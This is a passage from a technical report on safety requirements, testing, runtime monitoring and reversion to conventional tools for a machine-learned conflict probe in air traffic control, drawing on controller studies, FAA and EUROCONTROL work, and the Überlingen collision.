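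An empty list of warnings can mean that the probe has checked every pair of flights and found no risk above the threshold, that it could not predict one of the flights, or that it has stopped running. The display needs to mark these cases differently so that the controller can tell them apart. For a flight the probe could not predict, a mark on the flight's label works better than a message beside the list, because a controller who sees no warning has no reason to look at the list.

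- **LS-20 (UCA-3):** The probe has no valid prediction for a rare turboprop and leaves its pairs off the list. The planning controller takes the empty list as a completed check and agrees an entry height in the path of another flight.

### Experiments with controllers

No experiment described here tested a learned probe's calibrated confidence with working controllers. The two largest European studies examined a related topic, explanations of proposed solutions.

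MAHALO, a SESAR research project, used an AI agent that found conflicts and proposed a new heading. Westin, Borst and colleagues tested it on 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results of 32 (*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, 2022). Each controller completed 18 runs. The proposals matched the controller's own style, the group's style or a calculated optimum. The display showed the proposed heading alone, with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or with both the diagram and a text explanation that included the intended passing distance.

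The extra information had no significant effect overall, though acceptance tended to be lower with it. Controllers whose preferred passing distance was close to the proposed one tended to respond better. Westin and colleagues suggest that more detail made it easier for controllers to see when a proposal differed from their own preference. If so, lower acceptance can be a sign of better understanding. The experiment cannot show whether explanations help controllers reject false alerts, because every run contained a real conflict.

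ARTIMATION, another SESAR project, compared three displays of a solution. The "black box" showed only the solution, the heat map also showed areas of safe and conflicting paths, and the storyboard explained the solution in steps and showed alternatives. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) tested the displays with 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students. The solutions came from a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by trial and selection, so the study did not test a learned model.

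All 11 experts preferred the black box, mainly because it was clear and let them decide faster. Participants worried that the heat map could hide radar information and that the storyboard could take up too much of their attention. They had 30 to 60 seconds to study each display, while SR-5 allows the controller 40 seconds in total.

In a later analysis of the same 21 people, *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) report that the heat map made participants more willing to use the tool than the black box did. Hurter and colleagues had found the black box significantly more acceptable, using the same two questions. The contradiction probably comes from how the teams processed or analysed the answers, and until someone resolves it, neither result is a sound basis for a requirement. Cartocci and colleagues also found lower mental workload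 with the heat map, measured from brain activity, but the type of display accounted for under 2% of the variation.

The DLR study by Nöhren and colleagues comes closest to displaying confidence. Ten people at the German aerospace centre rated the coloured conflict zones after a demonstration, and gave the maps 8.9 out of 10 on average. Only two had controller qualifications. Half scored the vertical view 6 or lower. That view matters most for A and B, and it shows every risk level in the same colour. The zones also took more than 10 seconds to update. The study collected only opinions, so it doesn't show how often people misread the colours.

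Research on likelihood alarms, which indicate how probable it is that an alert is true, gives limited support to graded warnings. Colcombe's dissertation compared two-stage and three-stage conflict alerts while participants did other tasks. Lowering the alert threshold increased false alarms and worsened performance on those tasks, and the third stage did not make up for this. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which studied a cockpit traffic display, found that missed conflicts were harmful enough to justify some extra false alarms, and left the benefits of likelihood alerts for further research. Engineers should therefore not lower a threshold assuming that a "low probability" label will make the extra warnings harmless.

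SafeOPS asked tower controllers about predictions of go-arounds, in which a crew breaks off a landing. According to CORDIS's *Integrating predictive AI into air traffic management workflows*, early results showed that controllers would accept go-arounds that the tool failed to predict if the predicted ones carried 90% confidence. This makes sense when controllers would handle an unpredicted go-around as they do today. But a conflict probe with a 90% threshold would not warn about A and B until 51 seconds before they lost separation.

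### Whether controllers need a probability at all

The experts' preference for the black box supports the practical objection that a controller with a minute left needs a decision, and a probability is one more thing to interpret. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) largely agree in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, which draws on both MAHALO and ARTIMATION. They argue that controllers in time-critical situations generally prefer any workable solution, and that the passing distance it would achieve is enough information. They recommend more transparency only for tasks without time pressure.

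This is a good reason to keep percentages off the tactical controller's display, but the probe still needs the error estimate to determine whether to issue a warning. A badly calibrated probability does the same harm when it is compared with the warning threshold, even if no controller sees it.

The objection is also weaker for the planning controller, who may be working 15 minutes ahead, because the probability could change what that controller does. An 11% risk at that range hardly justifies a radio call, but it could justify choosing another entry height if one is free. None of these studies tested that choice.

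The objection also does not apply to "no valid prediction", which is effectively an instruction to check the flight by hand. Cocchioni and colleagues suggest letting controllers choose what they see and when, and most ARTIMATION participants wanted the tools on demand. On-demand display suits probabilities and bands, but a busy controller will not open a menu to find out that a prediction is missing, so the "no valid prediction" mark has to appear automatically.

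### Example requirements

The engineers are responsible for all the requirements below.

| No. | Subject | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR-17 | Error estimate | For each aircraft type with at least 400 test climbs, 1 to 4% of observed climb rates shall fall below the 95% band. | Test on whole days kept out of training and calibration |
| SR-18 | Rare types | For every other type, the display shall mark climbs as "no valid prediction". | Replay climbs by rare types |
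| SR-19 | Missing prediction | Within 6 seconds of losing a valid prediction, both displays shall mark the flight's label, and keep the mark until the prediction returns. | Cut one flight's data in the simulator |
| SR-20 | Empty list | If the probe completes no calculation for 12 seconds, the list shall show "not available". | Stop the software during an exercise |
| SR-21 | Graded warnings | Colour shall show the time left to act, and no listed pair shall appear in green. | Replay LS-19 at several climb rates |
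| SR-22 | Detail on request | The planning controller shall be able to open a pair's conflict probability and height bands with one action, within 1 second. | Timed simulator test |
| SR-23 | Silence | Controllers shall tell within 5 seconds, in 95% of trials, whether an unlisted pair has no predicted conflict or no valid prediction. | Simulator trial in light and heavy traffic |

SR-17 counts only the slow climbs because they cause the conflict. A well-calibrated band leaves 2.5% of climbs below it. The shift in LS-15 would raise that share to 17%. A share below 1% would suggest that the band is so wide that it causes needless warnings.

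The trial in SR-23 could be modelled on earlier studies. The FAA tested the location and format of conflict-probe notifications with 18 en-route controllers, 12 of them retired. *How Do Visualization Choices Affect Human Decision-Making* compared two displays of the same conflict problem in low and high traffic. The trial should also include flights with missing predictions, since controllers cannot show that they recognise the mark if it never appears.

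SR-18 could create a lot of work for controllers. If two of the 40 aircraft in a sector have no valid prediction, controllers have to check 77 of the 780 pairs themselves, though they can dismiss many at a glance. If they cannot manage this in heavy traffic, the engineers need more data on the rare types or a conventional prediction for the aircraft without a valid one.

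## Specifying tests and performance monitoring

Nearly every requirement so far comes with a check, such as a replay or a simulator trial, but a check is weak evidence if it covers too few cases or the wrong kind. For example, a probe that detects all 50 conflicts in a test could still miss nearly 6% of conflicts in use. The sector, worked calculations and limits are again illustrative.

### The order of evidence

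Tests that cannot affect real traffic come first, so that engineers find most faults before any controller depends on the probe.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded traffic | Errors in predicted heights and times, number of warnings, computing speed | Missed conflicts, because controllers had already resolved nearly all of them |
| Simulated conflicts | Missed and late alerts in each kind of encounter | How often each kind occurs, or what controllers do with the warnings |
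| Real-time simulation with controllers | Whether controllers notice, understand and act on warnings | Rare errors, or habits that take months to form |
| Running unseen beside the current tool | Performance with live data, forecast winds and missing clearance entries | Any effect on controllers |
| Limited use in one sector | How controllers work with the probe in real traffic | Rates of rare events, or performance in other sectors |
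| Continued monitoring | Changes in traffic, predictions and controllers' habits | A change before it has affected some flights |

Conventional probes also went into service gradually. The FAA first installed its User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) at one centre, Indianapolis, in January 1996. According to GAO's *Air Traffic Control*, a review by the audit office of the US Congress, the FAA wanted to gain operational experience and settle the requirements for a full production system. GAO relied on performance data from the FAA and its contractor Mitre without independently verifying them. A provider introducing a learned probe could avoid that weakness by giving a separate test team the recordings and software to repeat the measurements.

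The aviation news site FlightGlobal reported that EUROCONTROL tested its MTCD probe at Malmö, where trial controllers shadowed the operational controllers, and at Rome, in a pre-operational trial covering two sectors above 29,500 feet. The site also reported that, after two years of field tests, EUROCONTROL concluded that MTCD helped controllers plan. That conclusion is evidence that the tool was useful, but not that it missed few conflicts, which is hard to measure in live traffic.

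### Simulated conflicts and how to score them

A test team can create conflicts by shifting recorded flights in time until their paths meet, as the Zurich researchers did. This preserves real climb rates and radar noise. *Methodology for Evaluating and Regression Testing a Conflict Probe* (Paglione, Oaks and Ryan) describes how the FAA's technical centre used the method. A typical scenario had 1,500 to 3,000 flights and more than 100 conflicts. The team also controlled the mix of encounters, because a probe easily detects two cruising aircraft meeting head-on but has trouble when a climbing and a descending aircraft on similar headings only just breach the separation minima.

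If engineers create 3,000 conflicts by time-shifting 100 recorded climbs, they have still tested the predictor on only 100 climbs.

Paglione and colleagues counted an alert as missed if it gave less than a minimum warning time, which was one to five minutes depending on the probe. They made an exception for "pop-up" conflicts, which the probe could not have predicted in time, for example because a controller had only just issued the clearance that led to the conflict. In their worked example, one aircraft received clearance to descend 125 seconds before it came too close to another. The probe warned at once, and the alert counted as valid although the minimum was five minutes.

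That is a fair way to judge software, but it would hide LS-1. A and B lose separation 213 seconds after A begins to climb. If A received its clearance just before it began to climb, a five-minute minimum would make the conflict a pop-up, and the warning 72 seconds before the loss of separation would count as valid. The controller still needs 155 seconds, so the test team should report pop-ups separately and apply SR-5 to them too.

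The choice of aircraft pairs affects the score even more. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) analysed tests of the conflict probe in ERAM, the FAA's en-route computer system, on time-shifted traffic. The tests counted late alerts as misses, because the probe almost never missed a conflict completely. It gave timely warnings of about 91% of conflicts in Washington's airspace and up to 99% in Chicago's. Only about 20 to 25% of its alerts were true, even after improvements that roughly doubled that share.

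In Washington, the probe judged up to 96% of pairs correctly, counting every pair that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet. Without credit for the pairs it correctly left unlisted, its best score was 19%. Many of those pairs were too far apart to concern a controller, so the 96% overstates its performance. The settings in the Chicago analysis removed encounters with flights well off their routes. A safety test of a learned probe should keep such flights, because they are likely to differ from its training data.

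Rein and colleagues also used 12 experiments on imperfect automation to estimate how often an aid must be right before it improves performance. Their estimate was 65% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 39 to 72%. Only two of the studies, both from one research group, found any harm. An analyst therefore has to derive limits from what controllers need, as SR-5 does.

EUROCONTROL's documents for conventional tools cover both testing and monitoring. EUROCONTROL (2010) published specifications for conflict detection, trajectory prediction and aids that monitor flights' progress. The STCA guidance from EUROCONTROL (2006) covers setting objectives, tuning, validation and monitoring in operation, and a set of EUROCONTROL guidelines for STCA includes sections on management responsibility and statistical analyses. For a learned probe, testing and monitoring must also cover the training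 data and every retrained version.

### What a simulation with controllers can add

The FAA's *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Willems, Masalonis and colleagues, 2016) was designed to find out how reliable alerts must be before controllers will accept them on the radar display. Eight controllers each worked 12 runs of 50 minutes, but a set-up error kept the relevant settings the same in every run. The main analysis used only six of each controller's runs. A test team should confirm before the first session that the settings under test change between runs.

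The usable runs still showed effects that replays could not. With alerts on the radar display, controllers took less than half as long on average to correct a poor height clearance. But observers' ratings suggested that controllers were less aware of the traffic, because they reacted to the probe instead of finding conflicts themselves.

Eight people are too few to reveal less common habits. If one controller in ten would stop searching for conflicts altogether, a group of eight would include no such controller 43% of the time.

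### How many conflicts a test needs

Suppose a developer claims that a probe misses fewer than 0.1% of conflicts. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent conflicts would be $0.999^n$. To support the claim with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 3{,}000$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a probe misses fewer than 0.1% of conflicts requires 3,000 conflicts without a miss, which takes 150 days at 20 conflicts a day. If the probe misses one, the test needs about 4,750 conflicts, or 237 days. Even a probe with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of detecting all 3,000 conflicts. A 30-day trial with the probe's output hidden from controllers and no misses in 600 conflicts would show only that the miss rate is below 0.5%, at the same confidence.

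A limit of 0.1% may also be unrealistic. In a two-hour Indianapolis scenario that Paglione and colleagues used as an example, the conventional probe missed 37 of 211 conflicts, or 17.5%, counting unexcused late alerts as misses. It would be more practical to require the learned probe to miss no more conflicts than the conventional one when both are tested on the same set, overall and for each common aircraft type.

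Detecting a change in use also takes a long time. To notice that the miss rate has risen from $p_0$ to $p_1$, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, engineers need about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

conflicts. For a doubling from 1% to 2%, this is about 800 conflicts, or 40 days. In that time the probe misses about 16 conflicts instead of 8. The calculation assumes that engineers learn of every miss. If they learn of only one in four, it takes about 160 days.

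### Prediction error as an early sign

Engineers can detect a change in climb rates much sooner. If individual climbs vary with a standard deviation of 300 feet a minute, the average of 25 independent climbs has a standard error of

$$\frac{300}{\sqrt{25}} = 60$$

feet a minute. A drop of 300, as in LS-15, is five times that and stands out clearly. Every climb provides a measurement, even with no other aircraft nearby, whereas only a conflict can reveal a missed alert.

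Prediction error is only an indirect sign of unsafe advisories. When engineers raised the warning threshold in LS-6, warnings came later, but prediction error would not have changed. Conversely, slower climbs can increase prediction error but do no harm on a route that crosses no other traffic. Engineers therefore have to monitor warnings as well as predictions.

Flights on one day are not independent, because they share the same temperature and wind. Suppose 10% of the variance in climb error is common to all flights on a day. The standard error for 50 climbs on that day is then

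$$300\sqrt{0.1 + \frac{0.9}{50}} \approx 103$$

feet a minute, instead of 42 if the climbs were independent. SR-15 alerts the supervisor when the average of 50 climbs is more than 150 feet a minute from the prediction. With independent climbs, chance alone would trigger it about once in 2,500 checks. If all 50 climbs fall on one day, it would happen about once in seven checks, even without a lasting change. Spreading the climbs evenly over five days reduces this to about one in 100.

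The extra alarms may be warranted, because predictions may really be worse on a hot day, and the supervisor needs to know that the same day. Engineers need a separate check over several days, because retraining the model after every such alarm would mean reacting to daily changes in the weather. Giving the predictor the air temperature as an input would reduce the shared error.

Missed conflicts can cluster for the same reason, so 150 days and 40 days are both minimum figures.

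### What to measure

| Measure | How engineers calculate it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Predicted minus observed height and time, by look-ahead time, phase of flight, aircraft type and sector | Slow climbs by one aircraft type |
| Warning time | Time from the first warning to the estimated loss of separation | Late alerts, including those caused by thresholds or smoothing |
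| Flipping warnings | Share of pairs that leave the list and return within two minutes | Unstable predictions, as in LS-4 |
| Calibration | Share of observed climb rates below the 95% band | A band that is too narrow |
| Inputs outside the training range | Share of flights with at least one such value | New aircraft types or unusual heat |
| Disagreement with the conventional predictor | Share of flights whose predicted heights differ by more than 1,000 feet five minutes ahead | A sudden fault in either predictor |
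| Controller overrides | Instructions that separate pairs the probe did not list, and listed pairs that controllers hide | Possible missed and nuisance alerts |

Engineers should track the largest 5% of errors as well as the average. In the Zurich study, Pérez-Castán and colleagues found that the mean error in predicted distance stayed close to zero at every stage of an encounter, even as the spread of errors grew. Some of the predicted distances were negative, which is physically impossible, and software can easily reject them.

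Flipping can affect several other measures. In the worked example by Paglione and colleagues, one pair of aircraft produced four separate alerts. Two counted as false, one was discarded, and the last counted as valid. Engineers who recorded only that the probe detected the conflict would not notice that the warning had come and gone.

The learned predictor's output can be compared with a conventional predictor's before anyone can observe the flight's actual climb. A disagreement does not show which prediction is right, and the comparison may miss unusually heavy departures if both tools assume the usual mass.

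Dividing the data also creates more chances for a false alarm. Five look-ahead times, three phases of flight and 20 aircraft types make 300 averages for one sector. If engineers tested each average weekly with a 5% false-alarm rate, they would get 15 false alarms a week. A limit of three standard errors in the unsafe direction would reduce this to about one every two and a half weeks.

### Estimating outcomes after an intervention

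When a controller has changed a flight's path, engineers have to estimate what would have happened without the change. They can compare the predicted path with the actual path up to the instruction, then extend the actual path from there under the previous clearance. They should not use the learned predictor for this extension, because its errors would affect both the warning and the outcome used to judge that warning.

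Suppose the controller stops A at FL340 after it has climbed at 1,380 feet a minute. Continuing the climb at any rate between about 675 and 1,405 feet a minute would have produced a conflict with B. If we assume A's rate for the rest of the climb would have followed a normal distribution with a mean of 1,380 and a standard deviation of 50, the chance of a conflict was about 69%. Engineers can count this encounter as 0.69 of a conflict instead of recording a safe outcome. They should also report the miss rate with all doubtful encounters counted as conflicts, and with none counted.

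The FAA's scoring rule would be misleading in live traffic. Paglione and colleagues discarded an apparently false alert if the probe had withdrawn it because of a clearance. This does little harm in a time-shifted scenario, where controllers issued their clearances without seeing the artificial conflict. But in live traffic, a controller may issue the clearance because of the warning, so the rule would discard true alerts and keep false ones.

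Overrides help engineers find missed alerts. If a controller turns one aircraft away from another and the probe did not list the pair as a conflict, the pair deserves review. The turn may have had another purpose, such as a shortcut or avoiding a storm, so someone has to examine a sample of recordings. This method also cannot find conflicts that the controller overlooked and that an unrelated instruction happened to resolve.

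### Research on runtime monitoring

Runtime monitoring means checking a model automatically while it is in use. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides monitors into three types: those that check whether operating conditions are as expected, those that check whether an input differs from the training data, and those that check whether the model's outputs or internal states look abnormal. The team demonstrated the approach on software that detects a runway during landing.

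In the example sector, a temperature limit checks operating conditions, a search for similar training flights checks inputs, and warnings that flip on and off may indicate abnormal behaviour. All three could miss the heavier departures in LS-15, which show up only when a monitor compares predicted and actual climbs.

Guo and Su (2026) take this approach in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*. They treat the problem as detecting when the pattern of prediction errors changes. Their method reduced detection delay on three road-driving datasets. It has provable guarantees on delay and false alarms, and does not need a detailed description of the change in advance. These results do not show how quickly it would detect a change in aircraft climbs.

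A simpler method of the same kind is a cumulative sum. Let $e_n$ be the amount by which climb $n$ falls short of its predicted rate, in feet a minute. The software calculates

$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + e_n - 150)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_n$ exceeds 1,500. While predictions are right on average, the subtraction keeps pulling the sum back towards zero. After a drop of 300 feet a minute, the sum grows by about 150 with each climb and reaches the limit after about ten. If errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 300, a false alarm occurs about once in 900 climbs. Shared weather would make false alarms more frequent, as it does for SR-15.

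In simulation, *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* calibrated each monitor on 50 unsafe runs of one aircraft manoeuvre and tested it on 500 others. The average miss rate stayed within the chosen limit, but the required warning time was only a quarter of a second. With 50 calibration runs, the method cannot guarantee a miss rate below about 2% unless it alerts all the time. A limit of 0.1% would require 999 unsafe runs.

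### Retesting a new version

Engineers should run old and new versions on the same conflicts, because differences in traffic could otherwise hide a difference between the versions. Paglione and colleagues illustrated this with the Indianapolis scenario. They added a 60-knot wind error to the weather forecast to imitate a worse version.

| Error | Original run | Run with wind error | Only the original run was right | Only the altered run was right |
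|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed alerts | 37 | 43 | 12 | 6 |
| False alerts | 449 | 522 | 167 | 94 |

Their test uses only the cases where one run was right and the other wrong. If these numbers are $b$ and $c$, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

The test statistic is 20.4 for false alerts, which is strong evidence of a difference. Paglione and colleagues concluded that the wind error had no significant effect on missed alerts, for which the statistic is 2 and the P-value is 0.16.

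But both kinds of error rose by 16%. The test results differ because the comparison of missed alerts uses only 18 cases. With the same proportions, the increase in missed alerts would have been significant at the 5% level if there had been about 400 conflicts instead of 211. Paglione and colleagues also misinterpret the P-value of 16% as the chance that the two runs were equally accurate. It is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two runs were equally accurate.

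A release rule that accepts any version without a statistically significant increase in missed alerts is therefore easier to pass with a smaller test. The developer should instead have to show that the new version is not much worse than the old one. In the Indianapolis example, the altered run missed 2.8 percentage points more conflicts, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 6 points, so it would fail a rule that requires this limit to be at most 1 point. With a test set of 3,000 independent conflicts, a new version that is as good as the old one would have about an 80% chance of passing that rule, provided the two versions disagree on no more than about 5% of the conflicts.

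After every retraining, engineers should repeat the replay tests, the simulated conflicts and the runs hidden from controllers. They also need new trials with controllers if the timing, number or appearance of warnings changes noticeably. Some of the test conflicts should come from traffic recorded since the last release, because repeatedly choosing versions by their scores on the same test set will gradually fit the probe to that set.

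### Alarm limits and responsibilities

Engineers can grow tired of alarms just as controllers do, and they may have the power to change the limits.

- **LS-21 (UCA-2):** After several alarms on hot days, engineers double the limit in SR-15 to 300 feet a minute. An airline then changes its fuelling policy, and its departures climb 200 feet a minute more slowly. No alarm reaches the supervisor, who keeps the learned probe in use although it now gives more late alerts.

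The requirements below therefore give control of the limits to the test team, which did not build the model. Engineers investigate the alarms, and the supervisor receives those that may require same-day reversion.

| No. | Subject | Requirement | Responsible | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR-24 | Test conflicts | Each release test shall use at least 3,000 simulated conflicts from at least 150 recorded days, with no flight in more than two of them. | Test team | Audit of the test set |
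| SR-25 | New version | The 95% upper limit on the extra share of conflicts that a new version misses or warns of late shall be below 1 percentage point. | Engineers | Test team runs both versions on the same conflicts |
| SR-26 | Unseen running | A new version shall run unseen for 30 days, and engineers shall explain every conflict that only the version in use listed. | Engineers | Test team reviews the explanations |
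| SR-27 | Lasting change | Engineers shall investigate any aircraft type whose average climb error over ten days exceeds three standard errors, calculated from the daily averages. | Engineers | Replay a drop of 300 feet a minute |
| SR-28 | Flipping warnings | Engineers shall investigate any week in which more than 2% of listed pairs leave the list and return within two minutes. | Engineers | Audit of the weekly figures |
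| SR-29 | Overrides | Each month, the test team shall review 50 randomly chosen instructions that separated pairs the probe had not listed. | Test team | Audit of the reviews |
| SR-30 | Alarm limits | Only the test team shall change an alarm limit, after replaying a drop in climb rate of 200 feet a minute. | Test team | Audit of changes |
| SR-31 | Briefing | Before a new version enters use, the supervisor shall tell controllers which aircraft types it predicts less accurately than the old one. | Supervisor | Short test of controllers' knowledge |

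SR-27 calculates the standard error from daily averages so that 50 flights on one hot day do not count as 50 independent measurements. With five climbs a day and the shared variance assumed earlier, the standard error over ten days is about 50 feet a minute, so the alarm limit is about 150. A type that climbs through the sector only twice a week would take six months to make 50 climbs. For such types, engineers must rely on pooled data from similar aircraft or on the "no valid prediction" mark in SR-18.

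## Specifying reversion to conventional tools

A monitoring alarm such as SR-15 helps only if the supervisor can switch to something better. Switching can cause harm too, for example by removing a warning that a controller was about to act on. The sector, its loss scenarios, workload figures and limits are again illustrative.

### Four levels of reversion

| Level | Who or what triggers it | How fast | What the controllers see | What brings the learned tool back |
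|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flight's prediction gives way to a table-based value | Software, when the learned predictor has no valid prediction | At the next radar return, within 6 seconds | A small mark on the flight's label | One minute of valid predictions |
| One flight phase, aircraft type or sector | Supervisor, after an alarm such as SR-15 | Within 10 minutes | A mark on every affected flight | Engineers find the cause, and the error over 50 climbs returns to normal |
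| The whole learned probe gives way to the conventional one | Supervisor, or software if the learned probe stops | Within 10 minutes, or 12 seconds if it stops | The name of the probe in use above the list | Supervisor's decision at a change of shift |
| Unaided control | Supervisor, or software if both probes stop | At once | "Not available" in place of the list | Ten minutes of normal running by either probe, then the supervisor's decision |

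The narrowest level of reversion that removes the fault is usually best, because it keeps the predictions that are still good. In its safety support case, EUROCONTROL planned for the first level by letting its trajectory software fall back on BADA.

Maastricht's control centre already has a conventional tool that switches methods flight by flight. The tool, a near-term conflict alert described by De Rooij and colleagues, projects each flight six minutes ahead along its cleared route. If a flight leaves its route or flies on an assigned heading, the tool instead extends that flight's current track in a straight line.

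Controllers without a probe may still have simpler aids. At Maastricht, they can select two flights and see how close their present tracks will bring them. But the tool doesn't account for height, and a controller has to suspect a conflict before selecting the pair.

### Why STCA should stay independent

STCA should keep running unchanged at all four levels because it adds what EUROCONTROL's guidelines call "independent alerting logic" to the controller's work. Giving STCA the learned trajectories could reduce its nuisance alerts by improving its predictions, but in LS-1 it would then warn no earlier than the probe, 72 seconds before the loss of separation instead of 120.

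Even a separate STCA shares the probes' surveillance data and may also use the heights that controllers enter. NETALERT (2019), a EUROCONTROL newsletter on safety nets, describes how STCA at Maastricht guards against wrong entries. When a crew selects a height outside the expected band, STCA overrides the height that the controller entered. Such an STCA could still warn about A and B in LS-2, where the controller forgot to enter the new clearance.

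STCA can also depend on the equipment that carries its alerts to the display. On the night of 1 July 2002, technicians in Zurich had switched the radar displays to a fallback mode that removed the visual STCA alerts. While the displays were in this mode, two aircraft under Zurich's control collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. According to the German accident investigators, the BFU, the controller on duty knew that the mode required wider separation but not that it removed the visual alerts. Neither the memorandum announcing the mode nor the system manager's briefing explained this loss.

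The STCA software was still running that night, but its visual alerts used the connection that the technicians had cut. The BFU estimates that a visual alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the aircraft collided. A loudspeaker with its own connection sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room heard it.

In the example sector, STCA therefore needs its own path to the display as well as its own calculation. EUROCONTROL's guidelines also require that controllers and supervisors can see when STCA is unavailable.

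STCA cannot replace a probe, because it leaves far less time. NETALERT puts the typical STCA warning at 90 to 120 seconds before the closest approach. A and B lose separation about 26 seconds before their closest approach, so the controller would have roughly 64 to 94 seconds, compared with the 155 that SR-5 requires. The planning controller would get no useful warning. The guidelines also caution against expecting STCA to give enough warning in every relevant situation.

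An analyst should therefore not accept a slow reversion on the grounds that STCA will catch whatever the controllers miss. Damidau and colleagues applied a similar rule to the next layer of protection, giving no credit for airborne collision avoidance when they assessed hazards related to STCA.

### When the conventional probe is no better

Reverting to a conventional probe doesn't help if it depends on the same faulty data as the learned one. A missing clearance causes errors in both, and false satellite positions can too. If the surveillance data are at fault, controllers need wider separation rather than another probe. Zurich's manual, for example, required 7 nautical miles instead of 5 in fallback mode.

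Switching to a conventional probe can delay warnings. Suppose aircraft A climbs at 1,100 feet a minute and both probes expect 2,000. The learned probe, with its 5% threshold, warns 160 seconds before the loss of separation. A conventional probe that adds a 500-foot margin to the vertical minimum warns about 106 seconds before. Their prediction errors are the same, and SR-16 compares only those errors, so the supervisor also needs to see which probe would have warned earlier.

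A conventional probe can also go out of date while nobody uses it. Its aircraft tables may lack a new type, or engineers may forget to enter a new route.

- **LS-22 (UCA-3):** A new departure route opens, and engineers add it only to the learned probe. Months later the supervisor orders reversion. The conventional probe predicts departures along the old route and shows no conflict, so the planning controller agrees an entry height in the path of one of them.

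The remedy is to run the conventional probe all the time, with its output hidden from controllers, and to give it every data update and release test that the learned probe gets. A fallback that has already been running on live traffic is much less likely to behave unexpectedly when controllers switch to it.

### Confusion at the switch

Ordinary weather will cause some alarms. If one aircraft type makes 50 climbs a day, SR-15 would raise an alarm about once a week even with no lasting change. Reverting each time would mean about 50 reversions a year and as many returns. Controllers could easily lose track of which probe they were using, and the two do not offer the same protection.

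- **LS-23 (UCA-1):** The tactical controller clears A to FL390 but forgets to enter the new height. The learned probe would have checked the height selected by the crew, as SR-1 requires, but the supervisor switched to the conventional probe an hour ago. It shows no warning, and the controller, who thinks the learned probe is still in use, gives neither crew a new instruction.

The condition for returning should therefore be stricter than the condition for leaving, including for single flights. Under SR-8, the probe uses the observed climb rate when it differs from the predicted rate by more than 400 feet a minute. A height error of 100 feet in one radar report changes a rate measured over 30 seconds by 200 feet a minute. If a flight's true difference is 300 feet a minute, one such error could push it over the limit and back. A single error could not switch the probe back to the predicted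 rate if the difference first had to stay below 200 feet a minute for a full minute.

The list of predicted conflicts also changes at reversion. Suppose the learned probe lists eight aircraft pairs and the conventional probe lists nine, with five in common. Three warnings disappear and four new ones appear. If each change takes 15 seconds to check, the tactical controller needs nearly two minutes to check all seven.

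- **LS-24 (UCA-1):** The tactical controller has seen the warning about A and B and intends to stop A's climb after finishing a radio call. During the call the supervisor switches probes. The conventional probe predicts that A will pass safely above B, and the warning disappears. The controller returns to the list, finds nothing to do, and lets A continue.

To prevent this, the display should keep the old warnings, clearly marked, until a controller removes them. Aircraft pairs that controllers had hidden should reappear, because the decision to hide them was based on the old probe's information. The planning and tactical controllers' displays also have to change at the same time, or the two controllers will be discussing different lists.

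### Evidence on taking over from automation

Controllers can perform badly when a detection aid fails. In experiments by Metzger and Parasuraman and by Rovira and Parasuraman, controllers detected fewer conflicts when the aid was imperfect. The detection rate fell as low as 25% in the Rovira and Parasuraman study.

These results probably exaggerate the danger of a planned reversion. The controllers in both studies worked with an unreliable aid, whereas a supervisor who orders reversion also tells controllers to start searching for conflicts. But neither experiment measured how much skill controllers lose after a year of dependable warnings, or how long they take to recover it.

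Even a moderate loss of skill matters if reversions are frequent. Suppose a busy sector has one conflict an hour, and controllers need 25 minutes after each reversion to search as well as they once did. If they miss 10% of conflicts during that time, they would miss about two a year with 50 reversions. At the 1% assumed earlier for unaided controllers, they would miss about one every five years.

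Practice can lapse, as it did at Zurich. The BFU found that several controllers knew too little about the fallback mode and that the centre did not train them in it regularly. Staff shortages had also reduced refresher courses from twice a year to once, and the courses included no comprehensive simulator training for emergencies.

Controllers in the example sector should regularly practise using the conventional probe in quiet traffic and searching for conflicts without any probe in a simulator. The simulator practice is hard to score from one session, because a controller who finds all ten conflicts could still be overlooking a quarter of conflicts in the long run. But if 40 controllers each face ten conflicts, the provider can judge the group on 400. If the true miss rate is 1%, there is only about a 2% chance that they overlook nine or more, whereas at 5% they almost certainly would.

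A good score would show that controllers can still find conflicts, but not that they keep looking for them on an ordinary day. Each session has ten conflicts, far more than controllers meet at work, and they know they are being tested.

### Traffic that controllers cannot handle without the tool

Under EUROCONTROL's guidelines, providers should ignore STCA when they calculate how many flights a sector can take. NETALERT, by contrast, classes aids such as conflict probes as tools, which providers may introduce to increase capacity and which may change how controllers work. If a provider accepts more flights because the learned probe saves time, controllers will still have to handle those flights when the probe is unavailable.

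The timeline below shows the problem on a busy afternoon in the example sector. It assumes the following:

- 60 flights enter each hour, of which 40 are cruising and 20 are departures, nearly all of one aircraft type.
- With the learned probe, each flight takes 40 seconds of the tactical controller's time.
- Without a usable prediction, each departure takes 85 seconds.
- The tactical controller should be busy for no more than 70% of the time, or 42 minutes in each hour.
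- The provider has not adopted SR-8, because of its extra false alerts.

With the learned probe, the work takes 40 minutes an hour, or 67% of the controller's time. Without predictions for departures it takes

$$40 \times 40 + 20 \times 85 = 3{,}300 \text{ seconds}$$

which is 55 minutes, or 92%. To get back below 70%, the sector can accept only ten departures an hour.

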